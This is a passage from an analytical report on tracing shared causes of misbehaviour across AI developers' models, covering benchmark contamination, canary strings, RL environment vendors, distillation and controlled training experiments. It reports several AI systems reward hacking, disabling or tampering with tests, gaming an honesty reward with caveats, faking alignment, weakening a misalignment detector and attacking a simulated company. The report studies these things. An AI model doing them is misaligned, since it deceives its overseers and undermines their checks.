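- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about a missing username and reproduced the exact fix, which also covers a missing password. A programmer who knew Django could have guessed some of this two-line change.
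- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy project. But the fix deletes that comment, so it must have been in the earlier code too. Claude could have learned it from Astropy's source without ever seeing the fix or the benchmark.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training. The likely source is the public repositories, which many developers use as training text. OpenAI's contamination tests on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This difference makes it less likely that GPT-5 was leading the other models to the answers. However, OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model, so readers can't tell from its report which developer's model had memorized the most.

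The file path, the comment and the code that Claude recalled also illustrate the multiplication problem. All three come from the same few lines of one file, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### Marker strings

Some benchmark authors plant an arbitrary detail in a dataset's files. This detail, called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that lets developers recognize the files and leave them out of training. If a model repeats the string, it has probably trained on text that contained it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the filtering works only if developers cooperate.

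The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language tasks. Its 32 hexadecimal digits allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so no model could produce it by guessing. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a forum post, lists GPT-4, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that have reproduced it.

A model can learn the string without seeing a single BIG-bench task, because other benchmarks copied it into their own markers and bloggers have included it in articles about testing AI. The string alone therefore doesn't establish the conclusion of another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence is better for GPT-4-base, an early version of GPT-4. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), the model also recalled large portions of the code for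 four of the 19 benchmark tasks that testers tried.

The same string may also have reached two companies' models for different reasons. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark material. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this choice, arguing that searching for the benchmark questions also catches pages without the string. Anthropic, however, has often implied publicly that it does filter on the strings, and nobody outside the company seems to know how this one got into Claude Opus 4.5.

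The string practically proves that two models trained on some of the same public text, but it is little help in explaining why both special-case tests. Developers' collections of public text overlap whether or not they also bought the same hackable environment, so the string is about equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A string that appeared only in one vendor's environments would be far more useful.

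*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, tries to show which copy of a dataset leaked. Its canary string is in the public repository and is also attached to every item in an unpublished set of tasks. If a model repeats the string although its developer never had access to the repository, the private set has leaked. But the developer's lack of access would be hard to establish, since anyone can open a public repository and other sites may copy it. Using a different string for each set would be a simpler way to tell which one leaked. Many older benchmarks have no canary string. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that this is true of ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, which are all widely used.

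### Models that name the wrong maker

When users ask a chat model who made it, it sometimes names a competitor. Users have often taken what looks like a copied error as proof that one company copied another's model. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek denied copying and blamed widely used datasets that contained OpenAI links.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models misidentified their origins. When they compared outputs, different models usually had distinct patterns, while versions of the same model had similar ones. They concluded that the misidentification came from hallucination, not from copying or reusing another model. In their account, unless a developer teaches its model who made it, the model falls back on whatever its training text mentions. Their evidence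 counts against a company having simply renamed another's model. It is weaker against distillation, because a model trained on a modest number of another model's answers could pick up a false name and still write quite differently.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models more aggressively. Its 12 prompts raised the model's origins indirectly, for example by asking which organization a film detective would accuse of creating it. An AI questioner followed up on evasive answers up to three times, and each prompt was used in ten separate conversations. The models directly claimed a wrong identity in between 0% and 82% of their conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so most often. Most of the wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

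That last result weakens the case for copying, because these are among the companies most discussed in writing about AI, and a model guessing from public text would often name them too. Krishna and Jain see the pattern as a possible sign of distillation but call their results correlational. Their prompts encouraged role-play, an AI judge gave all the final verdicts, and their spot checks found that the judge was inconsistent in separating direct claims from indirect ones.

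When a model misidentifies itself, the wrong name is more informative if public text can't easily explain it. Li and colleagues list a report that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. Chinese web pages mention Baidu's model often, so ordinary training text could account for this. That explanation would be less plausible if two companies' models both gave the same unreleased product name.

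### Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer"

Canary strings and false names mostly come from training text, but a quirk can also come from RL environments. In February 2026, during the RL training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributed the habit to environments whose prompts did mention one, and concluded that the model had carried it over to other tasks.

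At about the same time, the model also began piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because of these forms of reward hacking, and changed the environments to stop the model from learning them again.

If a second developer's model showed both habits, the disclaimers would be weak evidence of a common cause, because any developer whose honesty reward favors caveats could end up with a model that adds too many. The notes are more distinctive because they serve no purpose on a task without a reviewer. They could still arise independently, since many graders are language models that read the whole answer, and any model might learn that addressing its grader raises its score. If both models used the word "reviewer", that would be better evidence than the habit of writing notes, and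 a match in the full wording would be better still.

Anthropic hasn't named the environments or explained how it traced the notes to them. A developer could search its prompts for the word and check whether the notes first appear in checkpoints saved after training on the suspected environments. It could then train two copies of an earlier checkpoint, one with those environments and one without. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison, so its explanation is plausible but rests on its own reading of the records. An outside investigator would have only the notes, and could use them to decide which environments to ask about.

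### How a trace can mislead or disappear

A very distinctive match shows that something carried the detail into both models, but it doesn't show what. If one developer distills another's model, the new model can pick up a quirk from an environment that only the original trained in. If users post and discuss a model's odd phrase online, the phrase can enter the next round of training data at every company. An investigator should therefore check whether the phrase was already public when each developer collected its data.

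A model can also pick up quirks from several sources. Textual critics face the same problem when a scribe copied from two manuscripts, because the copy can share errors with two unrelated families of manuscripts. A model might share one quirk with a second company's model because both companies used the same vendor, and a different quirk with a third company's model because both were trained on the same website. Each match has to be traced separately, and both may be unrelated to the misbehavior under investigation.

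Developers also remove quirks that embarrass them. Krishna and Jain found that direct false claims of identity fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They suggest that the newer versions had better identity training, though they haven't confirmed it. A developer can teach a model its own name without changing anything else the model learned from the same source. Similarly, a developer could stop a model from writing a telltale comment while the model kept special-casing tests. Copying errors are better evidence of a common source when later scribes can't easily correct them, and the same is true of quirks in models. A wrong company name is easy to notice and fix, while an odd habit in naming variables may survive for several versions.

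Training can also hide evidence by accident. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning in some training runs. It tries to avoid this because it fears that doing so teaches a model to conceal how it reached an answer. An investigator who relied on that reasoning could miss a shortcut the model still takes. For these reasons, older versions of a model and checkpoints from before its final training are often better places to look for a quirk than the current version.

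## Tracing the environments, data and vendors that developers share

An investigator who suspects that two developers' models picked up a fault from the same source next needs to identify that source. Much of the answer would be in the companies' purchase and training records, most of which are private. Interviews, company statements, a data breach and several lawsuits have made parts of the supply chain public.

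### Environments bought from vendors

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that have started selling RL environments. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, and most sell under exclusive contracts. A flaw in one of these vendors' environments would usually reach only one developer.

Two vendors' founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Mercor, a large data vendor, offers both, as its chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. The company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer AI labs. For its most important customers, separate teams build custom data that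 only the customer owns. Some leading developers may order 50,000 custom tasks a month.

The newer labs therefore seem more likely than the largest developers to train on identical environments. But exclusive tasks can still share components. Foody said that customers with exclusive teams also benefit from the infrastructure Mercor has built. He didn't specify whether that includes grading software, but if it does, one bug could affect customers who never received the same task.

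Kourabi and Patel also describe who buys from whom, though much of this is their belief rather than documented fact. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors and that OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the purchases. They also believe that Surge, a data company that serves American developers, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, one vendor could link companies that otherwise have little to do with each other.

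Two vendors can also make the same mistake independently. Many vendors build copies of popular software for models to practice on. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports on one such company, Fleet, and gives Salesforce and Excel as examples of software that AI developers want copied. A researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that most builders of website copies let an AI model write the code and end up with buggy copies. Buggy copies of Excel from two unconnected vendors would be a source of convergent pressure rather than a common cause, even if both rewarded the same shortcut.

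Customer lists and product versions mostly remain secret, as does how a developer used an environment after buying it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for RL versus producing worked examples. A vendor's sales records therefore can't prove that a developer trained a model on a product. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

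### Public tasks and code

Unlike most vendors, Prime Intellect publishes its environments. It also runs the Environments Hub, a public collection that Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* compares to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can inspect an environment there for defects, but downloading one creates no record of which models trained on it.

GitHub supplies much of the raw material for coding tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. An automated process kept only changes that added or altered tests, because those tests would become the grader, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that other developers run similar automated processes.

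Two developers could build a task from the same code change in the same project without exchanging an environment. If they both use the project's tests to grade the task and those tests are too weak, both get a weak grader. The shared tests could be a common cause of similar misbehavior in their models, whereas weak tests from different projects would be convergent pressure.

### Raters, web text and outside tests

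The companies that recruit human raters also work for several developers at once. After a data breach at Mercor, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was part of the data pipelines of several AI companies, and that the breach may have exposed how those companies select and label data. Lawsuits summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If Mercor or another vendor did pass material from one customer to another, neither customer's purchase records would necessarily show it.

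An investigator needs to know which firm supplied the raters and what instructions they were given, because two developers can hire the same people and tell them to reward quite different answers. The list of firms also has to cover past years. Scale AI was one of the developers' largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed much of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. A list of current suppliers could omit Scale even if its data had shaped a model's behavior.

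Web text is the hardest channel to investigate by comparing companies. Some public pages describe AI models that cheat on tests. A model might learn from them that AI models cheat, and later training could then reinforce that behavior. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but few if any leading developers will have trained without such text, so there is almost no comparison group.

Developers that use the same outside testing firm share a test setup rather than training material. A faulty setup can cause the same incident at several developers, as happened with the testing firm Irregular in 2026. But the setup can't have created the tendency behind the incident unless the developers trained on the test runs.

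### What distillation can carry

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic bases the accusation on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It published only a summary of this evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

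If Anthropic's accusation is correct, three other developers trained models on Claude's outputs. Any fault those models picked up from the outputs would have a common cause. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics for use in RL. If so, Claude's preferences could have influenced DeepSeek's model even if it never trained on text Claude wrote.

Distillation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the outputs. Researchers reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that this works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Rival developers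 usually start from different models.

Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. That shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift. But the link between the direction and the numbers is specific to each model. When Blank and colleagues shifted OLMo's activity in OLMo's own directions for a set of traits, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. This is indirect evidence about transfer, because they measured prediction and did not train OLMo on Qwen's numbers.

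*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than within one. Even within one model, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a Qwen student named wolves as its favorite animal in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

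Still, traits can sometimes pass between different starting models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on more of the numbers their teacher generated. With one model as the starting point for both teacher and student, the teacher's favorite animal stood out from the alternatives for two of 16 animals after 1,000 examples, and for 14 of 16 after 40,000. Transfer between model families was noisier, but Dong and colleagues could still detect it by comparing each student with one whose teacher had no special preference. A small pilot could therefore miss a trait that appears when a developer trains on the full dataset.

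A model's ordinary answers may pass on more of its behavior to another model than the numbers it generates do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicted with a risk of harm to people. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which concerned safety. Tang and Yen trained separate copies of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B on each version's correct answers. The copy trained on the harm-avoiding version's answers avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios, compared with 28.1% for the copy trained on the harm-accepting version's answers.

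Much of that difference came from about 2% of the words and word fragments in the answers, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen excluded those words and fragments from training, the gap shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. But when they repeated the main experiment with teachers built from a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed.

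Tang and Yen also had Granite write its own answers while a Qwen teacher only scored them. Granite's harm avoidance was 42.5% with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one. This makes it more plausible that a borrowed grader can pass on its tendencies. However, these teachers scored answers with their own word-by-word probabilities, which contain far more information than a rubric grade.

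### The audit in order

With access to the developers' records, an investigator can narrow the list of suspects in five steps.

1. **List the inputs of each affected model.** The list should cover environments, datasets, teacher models, automated graders and rater instructions, with the version and dates of use for each. It should also cover the model's predecessors, whose logs may have gone into later training. A column in SC Media recommends a dated record for every outside test, including the software version and the network settings. The same habit would make training inputs much easier to trace.

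2. **Find the overlap.** A shared vendor name is only a starting point. The investigator should look for the same environment in the same version, and then for smaller common parts such as a grader, a setup script or a source project.

3. **Check that the shared item came before the fault.** Each developer can test checkpoints from before and after the item entered training. If an earlier checkpoint already has the fault, the item did not create it at that developer, although it may be helping to sustain it.

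4. **Compare developers who used the item with those who did not.** This requires data from developers whose models don't show the fault. Among affected developers alone, many harmless items will turn up on every list.

5. **Check whether heavier use goes with a higher rate.** The amount that matters is how much the model trained on the item, which can differ greatly from how much the company bought. Barber and Denain's interviewees explained that a task teaches nothing if the model always fails or always passes it, and that a developer might discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A model that quickly finds a shortcut may therefore stop seeing the flawed task early, so doubling the purchase need not double the effect.

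### An invented example with six developers

Suppose six developers run the same coding test and share their records. Vendor P is popular, while vendor Q has only three customers.

| Developer | Uses vendor P | Q's share of RL attempts | Began using Q | First checkpoint above 10% | Current rate of special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 12% | March | April | 31% |
| B | Yes | 8% | May | June | 24% |
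| C | Yes | 3% | June | July | 14% |
| D | Yes | 0% | Never | None | 6% |
| E | Yes | 0% | Never | None | 5% |
| F | No | 0% | Never | None | 7% |

Models from Q's customers special-case tests 23% of the time on average, compared with 6% for the other developers' models. The rate rose at each customer shortly after it began using Q, and heavier users have higher rates. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if Q had nothing to do with the fault, the chance that its three customers would be exactly the three affected developers is 1 in 20. If Q is the cause, that chance is close to 1, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20.

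The evidence against P is weak. Its customers average 16%, against 7% for F, the only developer that doesn't use it. But a single company is a weak basis for comparison, and D and E have lower rates than F despite using P. All three affected developers are P's customers, but so are all the members of 10 of the 20 possible groups of three, so this would happen half the time even if P were harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 2. If F also bought from P, the ratio would be 1, and the comparison would provide no evidence about P.

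The table doesn't rule out P either, because D and E may have bought different tasks from it, or a later version with the defect fixed. When nearly every developer uses the same vendor, the investigator can still compare which versions they used, when they started and how much they used, since these differ more between developers than whether they use the vendor at all.

The evidence against Q is weaker than a ratio of 20 suggests if the investigator found Q by searching for a match. Among 40 harmless items, each used by three of the six developers, about two would match the affected group by chance. The amounts of use strengthen the evidence, because three shares of use assigned to the six developers at random would line up with the three highest rates in the right order only once in 120 times.

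But A, B and C may buy from Q because they do the most RL on coding, and that much training may produce the shortcut with or without Q. This would also explain the higher rates among heavier users of Q's environments and, if each company expanded its coding RL when it signed with Q, the dates. Comparing developers that do similar amounts of coding RL would help, but it would be better to compare two similar models from one developer, only one of which trained on Q's environments.

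### Comparing inventories without revealing them

Developers have good reasons not to show one another such records, but they could compare *hashes*, short strings that software calculates from files. Identical files produce the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Each developer could hash every item in its inventory and share only the hashes. A match would point to a shared file, and the contents of the other files would stay unreadable.

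This hides a file only from people who don't have it. A competitor with a copy of a public collection or a vendor's product can hash that copy and look for it in the list. A method called *private set intersection* reduces this problem. Developer A picks a secret number *a* and developer B picks a secret number *b*. For each item *x*, with its hash H(*x*) treated as a number, they work as follows, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover the secret numbers:

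- A sends H(*x*)^*a* for each of its items, and B raises each value to the power *b* and returns it.
- B sends H(*y*)^*b* for each of its own items, and A raises each value to the power *a*.
- A compares the two sets of results.

Since (H(*x*)^*a*)^*b* equals (H(*x*)^*b*)^*a*, the results match when both developers hold the same item. If B returns A's values in shuffled order, A learns how many items they share but not which ones. A dishonest developer can still add files it never used, to find out whether the other has them.

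Comparing hashes of whole files misses near-copies. If a vendor changes one line of a 200-line grader for a second customer, the hashes no longer match, although both graders may contain the same bug. The developers could instead hash every run of five consecutive lines. Each file has 196 such runs, and changing one line in the middle affects only five, so the other 191 still match. But a competitor can guess a short passage from its hash more easily, and standard code that appears in thousands of programs creates meaningless matches. For tasks from GitHub, the developers could also compare the identifiers of the original code changes, which stay the same even if the two companies built different environments from the same change.

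A trusted third party could read the full inventories and recognize reworded tasks or rewritten graders that hashing would miss. Companies that left Scale rather than let a competitor see their data requests would have to trust it. Holding several developers' secrets in one place is also risky, as the Mercor breach showed. Inspectors could reduce that risk by working on each developer's own computers and taking away only a list of matches. Vendors already know which customers received which version of a product, so they could answer some questions without new inspections, though they have little incentive to disclose a defect.

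*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers a guess that four to ten people could probably find out why models misbehave within a month or two if they had an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of the training environments. Such a sample could reveal many defects but would be poor at finding links between developers. If two developers each drew their own random 10%, an environment they shared would have only a 1% chance of being in both samples. If they instead submitted every item whose hash begins with an agreed digit, identical files would be in both samples or in neither. This method would still miss near-copies, though for coding tasks the developers could avoid that by selecting on the identifier of the original code change.

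## Training experiments that test a suspected cause

Training records can show that every developer with a faulty model used the same item, but those developers may have other things in common, as vendor Q's customers do in the invented example. To isolate the item's effect, someone has to train copies of one model with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

### Four experiments and what each explanation predicts

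| Experiment | If the item is a common cause | If the cause is convergent pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or repair the item and retrain | The fault shrinks at every affected developer | The fault stays or returns |
| Add the item to a clean model | The fault appears | The fault may appear too, if the item happens to reward it |
| Train several model families on the item | The fault appears in the affected developers' families | No firm prediction, since the item isn't what taught their models |
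| Train one model on separately built environments with the same kind of objective | The fault appears only where the item is present | The fault appears in most of them, although they share nothing |

The correction test consists of removing the item and retraining. The retraining has to start from a checkpoint saved before the item was introduced, because a model that has already learned a shortcut may keep it. Repairing the item is usually better than deleting it, because closing the loophole leaves the amount of practice the same. If Q's environments make up 12% of a developer's RL attempts, deleting them also removes that much coding practice, which could itself change the fault.

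Adding the suspected cause to a clean model's training shows whether it can produce the fault. Many other things may also produce it, so a positive result is weak evidence against convergent pressure. A negative result is more useful if the training run was long enough and the model resembles the developer's.

Training several model families on the suspected item shows how widely its effect extends. If the item explains a fault at developers A, B and C, it should produce that fault in models like theirs. If it doesn't produce the fault in C's model family, C's fault probably has another source.

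The most direct test of convergent pressure is to train copies of one model in separately built environments that have nothing in common except similar objectives. If the fault still appears in nearly every copy, a similar objective is enough to produce it. Using one model ensures that differences in pretraining don't affect the results. If a fault persists after a suspected shared item is removed, that is only indirect evidence of convergent pressure, because the cause could be another shared item that nobody has suspected.

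For example, five teams could each build 200 coding tasks that reward a model for passing visible tests, without sharing code, source projects or graders. Each team would also build a second version with hidden tests that a special-cased answer fails. Training two copies of the model on each version takes 20 runs. If special-casing rises with all five teams' visible tests and stays low with the hidden ones, convergent pressure can produce the fault. If it rises for only two teams, and both borrowed the same test software, that software is the more likely cause. Teams nearly always borrow something, so the experimenter has to check what they used, just as an investigator would check what the developers used.

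### Training clean models on hackable environments

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that used its own production coding environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in those environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault leads to harmful behavior in quite different situations.

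Models that the researchers strictly warned against hacking during training became far more misaligned than models that had permission to hack. Two models that misbehave differently may therefore still share a cause. If two developers train on the same flawed environment under different instructions, one might get a model that only cheats while the other gets a model that also deceives.

Outsiders could not repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic's environments and model weights are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use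 them. In another, they gave no hints in the prompt, but first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts, that described the loopholes.

All four models learned to hack under most training settings when the prompt included the hints. Both Olmo models also learned to hack from the documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that learned from documents, the average rate across the misalignment tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random seed, but one misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague and the other in 39%. With one run per condition, an experimenter could easily mistake a gap like that for the effect of an environment.

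Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the loopholes disabled. The smaller Olmo model still drifted somewhat toward misalignment, so hacking can't account for all of its later behavior. The synthetic documents had already raised misalignment in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any RL. Without these comparisons, the hackable environments would have seemed to cause all of the misalignment.

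Another group of researchers trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a varied set of coding environments without hints or documents, so the models had to discover loopholes themselves. Both learned to hack often, and they also hacked in some tests quite unlike their training. But they showed almost no misalignment on the six tests of wider misalignment from Anthropic's 2025 study. Kimi sometimes failed a test of whether it would disrupt its monitor, but it had failed that test before the training too. Strict warnings against cheating, which had made matters worse in Anthropic's study, changed almost nothing.

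The same researchers produced emergent misalignment in both models with supervised training, so the models are not immune to it. The researchers' RL may have been too weak, especially on Kimi, or their tasks too narrow, since nearly all of them involved software. Another possible explanation is that hints and documents prepare a model to connect cheating with bad character. Hackable environments have produced hacking far more reliably than wider misalignment. If three developers' models cheat on tests and deceive their users, a shared hackable environment could explain the cheating, but attributing the deception to it would require separate evidence.

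### Hacker-Opus

In 2026 Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its own RL environments. It used environments that a model had exploited in at least one real training run or that reviewers had judged hackable. Anthropic wanted to see what its models might have become without its efforts to find and fix such environments.

Hacker-Opus became strongly motivated to score well and would tamper with its own reward function. In one simulation, it received a security exercise and could get the answer only by breaking into a simulated outside company. Anthropic reports that Hacker-Opus did this in 38% of runs, with an error margin from roughly 26% to 52%, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. About 50 runs would give a margin that wide. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about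 7%, far below 38%.

The checkpoint from which Hacker-Opus started never carried out unauthorized attacks either, so something in the added training made the difference. The loopholes are the obvious candidate, but the large amount of additional RL could also have contributed. The production models are a partial control, because they also had heavy RL, on environments that Anthropic had tried to clean. Repeating the run with all 80 environments repaired would be a tighter control. Anthropic also added all 80 environments at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether five would have been enough.

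The conclusion also depends on which tests the experimenter runs. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. An experimenter who ran only those tests would have concluded that the 80 environments did little harm.

### The same training in different model families

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured cheating on a simple arithmetic task. The model has to combine a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two program files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and tampering with either can earn the reward without a correct answer. Because a computer can check the arithmetic, the experimenters knew exactly how often a model passed without solving the problem.

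Eight models went through the same RL. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the actual task. The experimenters then added a step before the RL for the models that hadn't cheated, training them on 15,599 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200), o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. The examples had passed a filter that checked only whether the test accepted the answer.

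This small amount was enough to change the result of RL for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama3.1-8B, given the same examples and RL, stayed near zero, and the smaller Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A model that resists a suspected cause at one dose may not resist it at a higher one. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. Llama3.2-3B now reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly half with the other two. A developer whose model shows no fault may have used less of the item, so a fair comparison between model families has to use the same dose.

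Model families also rank differently from one experiment to the next in how readily they learn to hack. In EleutherAI's experiments, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen 3 models were more resistant than GPT-OSS and learned to hack very slowly unless they were asked to look for exploits. But Qwen3-8B cheated heavily in Countdown-Code after it was shown o4-mini's examples, and GPT-OSS did not learn to hack from Golechha and colleagues' documents. How a model encounters a shortcut seems to matter as much as its family. A test of a suspected cause should therefore present it the way the developer did. If the developer trained its model to copy another model's answers, the test should use worked examples, and if the developer ran RL in an environment, the test should do the same.

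The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's examples, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from RL alone, always changed the problem to one it could solve. Khalifa and colleagues think the examples taught a particular method as well as a general willingness to cheat. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, so comparing two copies of the same model would be more convincing.

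Cheating learned in one form can show up in another. Khalifa and colleagues later gave three of the models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI monitor classified 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's as cheating, up from 3% before the training. These solutions hard-coded expected results, although Countdown-Code had taught the model to disable the test. Hard-coding may therefore come from an environment that never rewarded it, so searching the training records only for environments that reward the observed behavior could miss the source.

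### Removing the suspected input

Khalifa and colleagues also removed o4-mini's cheating examples from the training set and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems correctly, a better result than with any other remedy they tried. Adding the examples produces cheating and removing them prevents it, so the examples caused the cheating in this model.

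The examples would matter much less in Qwen2.5-3B. From the RL environment alone, that model learned to cheat on about 60% of problems, so cleaning its examples would presumably not have stopped it. If two developers trained on o4-mini's examples, one using the first model and the other using Qwen2.5-3B, the examples would pass the correction test at the first developer and fail it at the second.

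Removal can also mislead within a single developer, because a second cause may take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains on vendor Q's environments and on its own, and both reward special-casing. It retrains the model with each possible combination of repairs:

| | Own environments repaired | Own environments not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Q's environments repaired | 4% | 28% |
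| Q's environments not repaired | 30% | 33% |

The four runs together show that either set of environments is enough to produce most of the fault. Repairing only Q's environments lowers the rate from 33% to 28%, and repairing only the developer's own lowers it to 30%, but repairing both lowers it to 4%. Testing one repair at a time would therefore suggest that neither set matters much. Adding either set to a clean model would suggest that each matters a lot, since the rate rises from 4% to about 30%.

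Testing every combination of suspected causes soon becomes impractical, because ten suspects would need 1,024 training runs. The developer can instead repair all ten at once and check that the fault disappears, then restore each suspect individually with the other nine still repaired. This takes 11 runs.

This plan can miss a cause, because two inputs may produce the fault only in combination. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated after training on the contaminated examples until RL began, and it didn't learn to cheat from RL without those examples. Restoring either input alone would have made that input look harmless. When the fault requires both inputs, repairing either one prevents it, so the company that supplied the examples and the one that built the environment could each prevent it alone. When either input is enough to cause the fault, as in the table, both need repair.

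### Evidence on convergent pressure

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from four developers, including the two DeepSeek models compared earlier. DeepSeek-V3 hacked 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but went straight from pretraining to RL, hacked 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four kinds of task, with V3 at most 0.8% and R1-Zero at least 12.1%. All training after pretraining differs between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats it as observational.

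The other three developers show the same direction:

| Developer | Model with less emphasis on RL for reasoning | Model with more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 0.9% | o3, 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 13.9% |

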